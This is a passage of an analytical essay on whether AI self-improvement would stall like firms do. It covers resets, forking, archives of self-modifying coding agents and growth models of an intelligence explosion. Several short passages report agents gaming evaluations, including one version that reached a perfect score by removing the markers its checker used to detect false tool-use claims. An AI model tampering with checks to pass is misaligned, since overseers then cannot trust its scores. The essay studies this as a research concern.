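Hanson proposed a reset of this kind for emulated minds. In his first book, he guessed that each emulation would become more fragile with experience and, after a few centuries of subjective time, would need to be replaced by copies of fresh scans of young humans. He thinks complex adaptive systems are hard to rejuvenate by replacing parts, as one can with a car, because their adaptations seldom sit in separate parts. Continual backpropagation is a modest counterexample, since it renews a network one unit at a time while the network keeps working. Nobody has shown that it would do the same for a leading language model.

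Firms can do something like what Hanson describes by hiring young people, but the new employees learn the job from those already there. Routines can survive a good deal of turnover, so a firm may replace most of its staff and still keep its old method. The beet-sugar firm eventually changed course, but it could not return to the way it was organized before the trouble began.

A firm also cannot undo a reorganization that goes wrong, because the people who left have taken other jobs and those who stayed have changed how they work. A developer can save a copy of an AI system before resetting it and restore that copy if the results are poor.

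However, the world will have changed since the old version was made. Lemire points out that old programs often stop working because the software around them has changed. An AI model from two years ago may similarly be unable to use current tools or unaware of recent results. The developer would have to teach it these things again, possibly with the same material that led to the problem.

### How a fresh system can inherit old habits

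Training from scratch clears the weights, but the developer usually keeps the data, the code and the tests. Each can carry the old method into the new system.

The risk is clearest when a new model is trained on its predecessor's answers. In the earlier case, methods A and B succeeded 60 and 50 per cent of the time. Suppose the old model had come to use B for only 1 per cent of problems. If the developer trains the new model only on answers that passed a check, about 0.8 per cent of those answers will use B. B will then be even rarer in the new model's training data than it was in the old model's answers, although the new model's weights started from random values. Nothing in the data would show that B could have become the better method with practice.

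Code can have a similar effect. A fresh research agent that opens an existing project will find training settings, measuring tools and file formats that suit the old design. Following them is usually sensible, because an experiment that ignores them takes longer to set up and is harder to compare with earlier ones. Tests matter even more, because the developer uses them to choose which new model to keep. If the tests reward what the old type of model did well, the developer may reject a new type even if it has none of the old habits.

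The developer could avoid all this by discarding the data, code and tests as well, but it would lose most of what it knows about building AI systems. Resetting one thing at a time is more practical. For example, the developer could train a small model without any of the predecessor's answers and see whether it solves problems differently. If it does, training on those answers was probably passing on a habit. If it does not, the cause may be the remaining data, or the old method may be the best one available.

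Partial resets have a narrower version of this problem. Liu and colleagues pulled their overtrained model back towards the original, which could remove only habits that the original did not have. Their method also needs a copy of the original.

### Knowing when a reset is due

The usual measurements can mislead developers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the three versions by their scores before reinforcement learning was the exact reverse of their final ranking. This is a small-scale competency trap, because the version that worked best at first had the least to gain from practice.

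The same thing can happen much earlier in training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. For a billion-parameter model with a long first round of training, the standard value of 0.1 gave the lowest error at the end of that round, but 0.3 gave better results after the model was trained further on reasoning tasks. They found that stronger weight decay helped later learning in models of up to 4 billion parameters. A developer that chooses models by their error after the first round could therefore keep selecting models that are harder to train further.

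A better test is to measure learning directly, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did by teaching Vietnamese to a copy of the model. There may also be warning signs that take less work to check. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the output layer passed corrections back to the rest of the network. The weaker this signal had become, the more the model gained from restoring the layer (rank correlation 0.83). Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails to learn a new task, its error becomes almost flat in most directions, which leaves little to guide training.

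All of these tests detect a network that has trouble learning, but they can't detect a healthy network that is practising the wrong method, because the developer would need a better method to compare it with. Lemire taught himself a way to check whether a number is divisible by 7, later learned a much better one while teaching his son, and can now barely remember the first. He switched without a reset once he had come across the better method.

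A developer who resets a system on a fixed schedule doesn't have to recognize the problem first. This is reasonable when the system recovers quickly, as in the primacy-bias experiments, where an unnecessary reset set training back only a few thousand steps. An unnecessary full training run uses far more computation, and a developer who believes the current system is working well will be tempted to postpone it. *AltNet* describes an earlier method that makes scheduled resets less disruptive by keeping several networks and resetting only one at a time.

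## Copying a system and running variants in parallel

A developer can fork a system instead of resetting it, and let one copy practise an unfamiliar method while the others carry on with the old one. If the method works poorly, the developer loses only the computing power that the fork used. Companies cannot copy themselves this way, and some writers think this explains why the best ones neither stay good nor take over. If so, companies are a poor guide to whether AI systems would stall from any cause that copying can remove.

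### Why good firms do not multiply

Some companies stay much more efficient than others in the same business. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the efficient ones do not copy themselves until their descendants fill every industry. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but they cannot replicate. A new division or spin-off may be nothing like its parent, because a company consists of people, whom nobody can duplicate. Branwen suggests that a company may not even preserve its own characteristics over time, which would help explain why it becomes sluggish.

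Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, using an equation from evolutionary biology that George Price devised:

Δz = cov(w, z)

Here z is a trait, such as output per worker, Δz is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is the number of successors each company leaves, relative to the average. The covariance measures how closely w and z vary together. Suppose half the companies in an industry produce 12 units per worker and leave 1.2 successors each, while the other half produce 8 and leave 0.8. The covariance is 0.4, so average output rises from 10 to 10.4 if successors exactly resemble their parents.

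If successors inherit only a quarter of what sets their parents apart, the average rises by 0.1. A company that was 2 units better than average would have children 0.5 better and great-grandchildren 0.03 better. Yudkowsky contrasts this with DNA, which copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters. That accuracy allows a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread, whereas companies have had perhaps ten generations. He therefore credits companies' complex features to human design, with bankruptcy adding only weak selection.

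Neither writer measured how closely spin-offs resemble their parent companies, and restaurant chains do copy a narrow routine thousands of times. Their argument is also a better explanation of why good companies fail to spread than of why any one company stalls.

Drawing on Branwen's essay, Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that AI firms would not have this difficulty. A developer could copy an excellent AI engineer, or a whole team whose skills fit together, and put the copies on a thousand projects. It would also be worth training the original far more deeply than any employee, because every copy would benefit. A developer with a gifted AI founder could make a hundred copies and give each one $100 million to start a different business.

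A developer can spread a skill by copying a system exactly, but needs variants to discover a new one. If all the copies are identical, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, so selection cannot improve them. Yudkowsky imagines tiny machines that reproduce from encrypted instructions, so that no error passes to their offspring, and concludes that they would hardly evolve at all.

### What a fork saves

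In the earlier example of a competency trap, the old method yields 10 units per use, and the new one reaches its full yield of 14 on the tenth use. A worker who switches falls 15 units behind while learning the new method. If a firm's 100 workers all switch together, they fall 1,500 units behind. An AI developer with 100 copies of a system can have one copy learn the method, falling 15 units behind, and then replace the other 99 with copies of that one. All 100 then yield 14 units instead of 10, a total gain of 400 per period.

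The table compares the two approaches with staying on the old method. The fork needs nine periods of practice, so its copies start work in the tenth.

| Total gain or loss after | All 100 workers learn | One fork learns first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | −1,500 | −15 |
| 9 periods | −900 | −9 |
| 10 periods | −500 | +391 |
| 12 periods | +300 | +1,191 |

Forking can make it worthwhile to switch to a new method when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose an organization has 100 workers and only eleven periods of work left. If everyone has to learn the new method, switching would leave them 100 units behind, so the organization does better to keep the old one. A developer that could fork its system would finish 791 units ahead by switching.

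A firm can run a pilot too, and the employee who learns first can teach the rest. But the others still need some practice after being taught. If teaching halved their losses, the other 99 workers would still fall more than 700 units behind.

Copying also weakens an optimal learner's bias against methods that start badly. In the earlier laboratory example, eight methods had begun poorly and only two of them were late bloomers, so the laboratory did best to drop all eight. If 100 copies of an AI system did each kind of work instead, one copy could test the doubtful method on the next project while the other 99 used the familiar one. Testing the six methods that never improve loses 6 units each, or 36 in total. Each late bloomer gains 2 extra units during its test, and then all 100 copies can use it on the last project and gain 7 each. The two late bloomers together gain about 1,400 units, so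 the developer should test all eight methods.

A test becomes more valuable as more copies can use its result, while the loss from running it stays the same. A test is worth running if pNg > c, where p is the chance that the method is a late bloomer, N is the number of copies, g is the gain per copy and c is the loss from running the test. With g = 7 and c = 6, a method with one chance in a thousand is worth testing if at least 858 copies could use it. A developer with many copies should therefore test methods that a small organization would be right to ignore.

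These savings depend on where the skill is. A developer can copy what a fork has stored in its weights, notes or code, but not a customer's trust or a chip that suits the new method. Replacing the other 99 copies also discards whatever they learned in the meantime, unless the developer can merge it into the new version, which Patel expects to be possible with future systems.

Faults spread as easily as skills. When an agent opened one of Xie's hidden files, the system stored what the agent learned there as an ordinary lesson, which contaminated the notes for later runs.

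### Copies with the same ideas

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert doubts that a developer could usefully direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. He points to the limits of human supervision and argues that the workers would all sample from the same distribution of solutions, so adding more would increasingly produce repetition.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Say there is a 40 per cent chance that the solution to a research problem is an idea the model never proposes. Otherwise, each independent attempt finds it with probability 0.01. The chance that n copies with one attempt each will find it is

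0.6(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This is about 38 per cent for 100 copies, 52 per cent for 200 and almost exactly 60 per cent for 1,000. Adding more copies cannot raise it above 60 per cent.

A second model helps if it misses different ideas. If each model misses 40 per cent of solutions, independently of the other, only 16 per cent are out of reach of both, so the limit on the chance of success rises from 60 to 84 per cent. With 100 attempts divided between the two models, the chance of success rises only from 38 to 42 per cent, because most attempts fail even when the solution is within reach. With 1,000 attempts, it rises from 60 to about 84 per cent. Variety therefore matters most to a developer that can run many attempts.

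Different models may have many of the same gaps. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and examined 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared these on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the Qwen family gave the same answer word for word.

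Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but they do not share a topic. When two answers to the same request express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their similarity is typically about 0.7, and 20–32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still more similar, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

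The reply also lets us separate ideas that models rarely propose from ideas they never propose. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the answers contained 37 different comparisons. Most of the rare ones appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once. If a good idea is merely rare, more attempts raise the chance of finding it. An idea that turns up on average once in a thousand attempts has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000.

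Changing the instructions spread the answers somewhat more evenly without clearly adding ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to choose a metaphor that other models would not, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain the rise.

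Nobody in this dispute has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People often compare time to a river too, so the models may reflect human habits. Lambert's objection about the limits of copies applies whether or not people's answers are more varied. But to compare copies with firms, we need to know whether a thousand copies would have fewer ideas between them than a thousand employees, and these experiments cannot settle that.

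Metaphors are also very different from research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an experiment in which experts judged an AI agent's research ideas to be more novel than those of human specialists, but the agent produced many duplicates. Scoring ideas one at a time cannot reveal this repetition, because a thousand ideas may each look new compared with published work and still follow the same few templates. A developer that runs many research agents would have to measure how varied their ideas are as a set.

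### Learning from one another too fast

Copies that start with different ideas can lose those differences by learning from one another. James March demonstrated this problem by simulating an organization in his 1991 paper, which made "exploration" and "exploitation" standard terms in the field.

March's simulation represents reality as a list of statements, each either true or false. Every member of the organization starts with random beliefs about these statements and no opinion on some. The organization's official beliefs, called its code, start out blank. In each period, members adopt the code's beliefs at some rate, and the code moves towards the majority view among the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. Eventually everyone agrees with the code and learning stops, whether or not the code is right.

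March found that the organization usually ends up knowing more if its members adopt the code slowly. Slow learners keep their unusual beliefs for longer, which gives the correct ones time to enter the code. Replacing some members with newcomers can also help when the rest learn fast. Newcomers know less on average, but they bring beliefs that the others have given up.

A smaller example shows how copying the better agent too soon can lose correct answers. One agent has the right answers to questions 1 to 6 out of ten, and another has the right answers to questions 1 and 7 to 10. The first scores 6 and the second 5. If the developer immediately replaces the second agent with a copy of the first, both score 6, and neither agent has the right answers to the last four questions. If the developer first compares the agents question by question, both could score 10.

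Later work suggests a compromise. In 2010, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling divided a simulated organization into small groups and varied how many links connected them. The organization learned most when the groups were semi-isolated. With only a few links, good beliefs still spread, but slowly enough that the groups could develop their own ideas before becoming alike.

Patel expects AI firms to spread ideas instantly, so their copies would learn from each other very quickly. March's result implies that such a firm would learn quickly at first but could then settle on worse beliefs than a firm that learns more slowly. In March's model, however, members forget an old belief when they adopt a new one. An AI developer can store every version of a system and every result, and it can show one agent another's evidence without overwriting what the first agent knows.

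In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. Groups of seven produced hardly more variety than groups of three. The effective number of distinct proposals rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Denser communication also made groups converge sooner.

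Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' roles and found that having them play experts from different fields did not make their ideas more varied. Leaderless groups of agents playing junior researchers had a variety score of 8.1, while groups playing the experts scored only 4.7. The expert groups' proposals were somewhat better on average, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9. The researchers attribute the low variety more to how the agents interacted than to a lack of ideas in the models, which fits March's account better than Lambert's.

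Discussion between agents can still help. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, reports that a system called VirSci, in which several agents discussed their ideas, scored 5.24 for novelty, while an earlier single-agent system scored 4.94. VirSci did best with eight agents and five rounds of discussion, and adding agents did not always help.

Sharing worked much better in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the system picks two agents, gives both the records of what each has tried, and lets each improve its own program code. It picks them by multiplying an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how far the tasks it solves differ from those that similar agents solve. The best agent solved 71.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 56.7 per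 cent for the best agent in a system that kept every line of agents separate. Both systems produced about the same number of agents. On Polyglot, a programming test in several languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that complete isolation wastes what separate agents discover. It does not contradict March, because the agents shared evidence without becoming copies of one another, and the selection rule favoured unusual agents. However, the runs lasted only 20 or 30 rounds, and in March's simulation the harm from fast learning appears at the end.

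### Keeping versions that look worse

A developer who always builds on the best current version will discard versions that need further changes before they become good. The developer can avoid this trap by keeping an archive of past versions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes the best-known system that does this. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but it uses a test instead of a proof.

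The system starts with one simple programming agent, which uses a language model whose weights never change. In each round it picks an agent from the archive and diagnoses one of that agent's failures. The agent then rewrites part of its own code, and the system tests the new version. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The system's rule for picking agents favours high scores but also gives neglected agents a chance. The probability of picking an agent is proportional to

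1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of test problems the agent solves and n is the number of working versions it has already produced. An agent that solves half the problems and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on Polyglot. The researchers also ran the system with one feature changed at a time.

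| System | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The original agent writes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The last row overstates the benefit of an archive. Without one, one bad change spoils everything that follows, and few developers would work that way. The fairer comparison is with the version that always builds on the highest-scoring agent. That version gained about 20 percentage points on SWE-bench, while the full system gained 30. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its lead there is probably not due to chance.

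The best agent's advantage came from keeping versions that at first scored lower. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a developer who kept only improvements would have discarded both. This is the clearest demonstration so far that an AI system can escape something like a competency trap by keeping a method that looks worse for now.

Exploration was expensive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The version without an archive and the version in which the original agent wrote every change each cost about $10,000. These systems change only the code around a language model, and a developer could afford far fewer variants if each needed its own large training run.

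Successors from 2026 give more evidence that archives help. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In one task, agents learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept. The median score over five runs was 0.71 with an archive and zero without one. The starting point partly explains this gap, since the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. In a second task, which involved training a simulated robot, the scores were 0.37 with an archive and 0.12 without one.

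The robot task also included a trap. The agents had to write a reward that would make a four-legged robot raise its body as high as possible. Standing tall is adequate, but jumping is better. Agents often settled for standing when they used the older procedure, which people had adapted by hand for this task, but almost always found jumping when they used the procedure they could rewrite. Both systems had an archive, so an archive alone does not guarantee that agents will get past an adequate solution. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that such improvement can accelerate itself.

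According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its descendants' successes as well as its own. For example, one agent might solve 6 of 10 problems and its descendants 20 of 50, while another solves 4 of 10 and its descendants 35 of 50. The first agent does better by itself, but when descendants are included, its success rate is 43 per cent and the second's is 65 per cent, so the system would usually build on the second.

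This comes close to measuring how good a method could become, which a competency trap hides. It doesn't work for a new agent that has no descendants yet, so the system adds some randomness to its choices to make sure agents with short records still get picked occasionally.

The Mendel Gödel Machine goes further by comparing separate family lines. When an agent fails a problem, it can study an attempt by an agent from another line and adapt what worked to its own code. With this method, agents using a small open model from the Qwen family improved from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. The resulting code scored 96.9 per cent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so most of what the agents had learned was not specific to one model.

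In all these systems, language models with fixed weights propose the changes. The archive preserves variety among the proposals, but it cannot supply an idea that none of the models would propose. Lambert's objection therefore still applies to these systems, although their large improvements suggest that the models could propose many useful changes.

### Choosing a winner

Running variants helps only if the developer can tell which one is better, and this gets harder as the number of variants grows. If 100 variants can each solve half of a large set of problems and the developer tests each one on 60 of them, the top scorer will typically solve about 66 per cent by luck. Testing it again on new problems would likely give a score closer to 50 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did something similar on SWE-bench, where agents started with 10 problems, moved on to 60 if they passed, and were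 tested on 200 only if they were among the best.

Running variants in parallel saves time but not computing power, so dividing a fixed computing budget among too many variants brings back the competency trap. If each method needs 20 units of computing power for practice before its potential is clear, a developer with 100 units can test five methods properly. If the developer tests twenty, each gets 5 units, and the results will mainly show which methods start well.

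A variant may also score well by exploiting the test, so a test that is good enough for comparing ten variants may be useless for comparing a thousand. Suppose one variant in a thousand finds a way to get a perfect score without doing the work. The chance of getting at least one such variant is about 1 per cent among ten variants and 63 per cent among a thousand. Because that variant has the highest score, the developer is likely to choose it and copy it.

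Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this happen on a small scale. In a side experiment, they used their system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect these false claims. The archive records every change, so people could trace what that version had done. The agents that manipulated their scores in July 2026, described earlier, did far more damage.

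The same cause can produce narrowing without any cheating. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) analyses AI systems that run experiments in a loop and change their own code after each one. It finds that such a system can narrow its changes to those that reliably improve its test score, even when the underlying system has not improved. The system then becomes practised at raising the score, much as in a competency trap.

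Branwen's essay describes a general solution that companies already use. Managers make decisions quickly, using plans and forecasts that may be wrong, and the market tests the company as a whole. This test is slow, and a bankruptcy does not show which of the company's millions of decisions was at fault, but managers cannot dispute the result, because a company that keeps losing money goes bankrupt. Patel accepts this point and expects AI firms to need profits and losses as an outside test, since a very large firm's internal plans could otherwise stop matching what customers want.

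An AI developer can arrange outside tests that give results sooner than bankruptcy does for a firm. It can give the winners of short trials, and a few of the losers, a full-scale training run or a period of real use. The full test should use problems the variants have never seen and a measure they cannot change. It will be much more expensive than the short trials, so the developer can run it on only a few variants and may leave out one that would have improved later.

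People can read every change in an archive of 80 agents, but with a million agents, the developer would have to let other AI systems do most of the checking. If those systems are copies of the same model as the variants, they may overlook the same tricks and undervalue the same unfamiliar methods.

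## How much of the argument from firms survives

An AI system could avoid much of the decay that firms suffer by being copied, reset and run in variants. That would undermine the prediction that AI self-improvement must stall, but improvement can continue without accelerating. A simple growth model separates the question of whether improvement continues from the question of whether it accelerates.

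### Avoiding decay and accelerating

Let A stand for the capability of a firm or an AI system. As an illustration, suppose it changes at the yearly rate

dA/dt = cA^φ − δA.

Here c sets the pace of improvement, φ measures how much current capability helps with further improvement, and δ is the rate of decay, for example through lost skills or rigid code.

If φ is below 1, losses eventually catch up with gains, and A levels off at (c/δ)^(1/(1−φ)). With c = 1, φ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, that level is 100. Without decay, the same system keeps growing but does not explode. If A starts at 1, it passes 100 after 18 years and 10,000 after 198, but its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year at the start to 10 per cent when A is 100 and 1 per cent when A is 10,000.

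Growth without bound in a finite time requires φ above 1. Decay then only sets a threshold, (δ/c)^(1/(φ−1)), that the system has to pass. With φ = 1.5 and the same c and δ, the threshold is 0.01. A system that starts at 1 is far above it, and decay delays the explosion only from 2 years to about 2.1. If δ were 2, the threshold would be 4 and the system would shrink instead. (No real system would become infinitely capable, so the model must stop applying at some point before then.)

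A competency trap mainly lowers c, because a system that keeps using an inferior method gets less improvement from the same effort. Halving c in the first case lowers the plateau from 100 to 25. With φ = 1.5 and no decay, halving c only delays the explosion from year 2 to year 4.

Most causes of stalling in firms therefore concern δ and c, while the dispute about an explosion is mainly about φ. A model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 shows why firms are a poor guide to φ. In it, technology improves at the rate

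dA/dt = kL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and k is a constant. λ is at most 1 and shows how much extra researchers add, given that some duplicate one another's work. β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A single firm can hire more researchers as it grows, but a whole economy with a fixed population cannot. For that economy φ is 1 − β, which is below 1.

In Toby Ord's analysis for Forethought, when AI does the research and A measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L then grows along with A, and φ becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.7, φ is 0.3 when a fixed number of people do the research and 1.3 when AI does it. In this model, AI research could explode under conditions in which human organizations would not.

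### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually estimate a related number, r, instead of φ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, assuming that AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed.

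In the report's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and even an endless series of doublings would finish within 8 months. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

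*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, defines r as λ/β. On that definition φ = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), so r and φ pass 1 together but otherwise differ. Ord uses r for what this report calls φ, which makes the literature easy to misread. The table lists Epoch AI's central estimates of r, as reported by Forethought, and the φ each would imply if λ were 1.

| Field | r | Implied φ |
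|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.71 |

The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate allows for a slowdown. Forethought raised its overall guess to between 1 and 4, because such figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, which an AI system on fixed hardware would lack. With λ = 1, that range implies a φ between 0 and 1.5.

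These estimates measure effort by the number of researchers in a field, and the adjustments are largely judgement. They also treat researchers as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If some discoveries need exceptional ability, running more copies of an ordinary researcher will not produce them. But AI systems can also become more able, which a measure of efficiency does not capture.

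Feedback loops also exist outside software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose discoveries help one another and whose output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result does not measure φ, because it combines several loops and depends on recent trends continuing. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives estimates, which are also judgements, of the chance that a single loop could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

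A newer estimate starts from how much AI helps researchers now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents, which is not yet enough, though it appears to be increasing.

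The data behind such calculations are weak. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient, which range from 1.5 times a year for the main training of small models to 10 times a year for all software improvements together. If research effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.4 using the first figure and about 2.1 using the second. They found no data on how much computing power laboratories use to run AI systems for their own research.

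Better data on past growth might not settle the question. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. In practice, some experiments have to wait for others to finish, and only so many researchers can do useful work at once. If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

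Ord points out that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to make each improvement shrinks towards zero, a condition that the continuous model obscures. Suppose chips double in speed after two years, and AI designers running on the faster chips need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Chip speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would settle at one doubling a month, which would multiply chip speed by about 4,000 every year but would not be an explosion in the strict sense.

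### Yudkowsky's reply

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky agrees that "most systems are recursively self-improving" if this means only that they contain at least one positive feedback loop. But a nuclear weapon also contains one, because each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer from familiar loops that a new one would be harmless. In his example, hydrogen bombs and supernovae both release heat by fusing light elements, but societies' control of hydrogen bombs doesn't show that they could control a supernova.

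A small difference in a feedback loop's strength can determine whether it dies out or grows, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9 new ones, a single neutron starts a chain of about 10 in total and the reaction dies out. If each leads to an average of 1.1, the hundredth generation has nearly 14,000. Someone who had observed only the first kind of reaction could truthfully report that every such loop they had seen died out.

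*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI, the boost that an improvement gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Burtsev shows that rapid progress does not prove this number is above 1, because more money or computing power can speed up research without changing it. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The slow progress of firms and the fast progress of AI therefore do not directly measure the loop.

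Yudkowsky also gives reasons to expect a stronger loop in AI. Software can be copied, while every human has to be taught afresh. He guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50, even with the severe bottleneck of having only today's computers for experiments. But that speedup is a change in c, which does not by itself produce an explosion. Yudkowsky says his reply does not try to make the whole case for an explosion. It does show that Chollet's examples are not evidence against a much stronger loop than the ones they describe.

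### Thorstad's objection

A sceptic about an intelligence explosion does not need the comparison with firms. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who predict an explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He considers long-lasting acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad's central reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He accepts that AI researchers would remember more than people do, but argues that the easiest discoveries are made first, whoever is looking. Copying or resetting AI systems would therefore not remove this cause of slowing, because it comes from the problem they are working on.

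His example of computer chips shows why it may still not be enough. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, while its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. To keep up that pace, research effort had to grow about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. The transistor count doubled more than twenty times in that period, about five times for every doubling of effort, so research can get much harder while r stays far above 1. Chip progress did not become explosive, but people still had to do much of the research, and a better chip did not automatically supply another engineer.

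Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. For instance, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess programs. Ord explains that this depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

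Thorstad's point about local evidence is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for an explosion using the example of Alan Turing, who designed a far better machine than an average person could have. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Modern estimates of r use more data but still cover limited periods. Ord, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, agrees that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule one out without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range.

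Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall but sees no reason for it to fall just above the human level. It argues, for example, that AI systems will probably be trained with far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. This makes a long period of acceleration plausible, but nobody has measured how much of that efficiency AI researchers could achieve.

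Thorstad's case is better than the argument from firms because it concerns the difficulty of research, which AI would also face, rather than failings that copying might remove. It gives good reason not to assume an explosion, but it does not show that r is below 1.

### What market entry already provides

A sceptic could also concede that single firms are a poor comparison and point to the market instead. The economy already has fresh starts and parallel variants, because new firms begin without old habits and many try different methods at once, while bankruptcy removes the failures. In the disk drive industry, for example, recording density rose steadily while most of the original firms disappeared. New firms had largely kept the decay of older ones from holding the industry back, but its progress did not explode. In the model, this is like removing δ while leaving φ unchanged.

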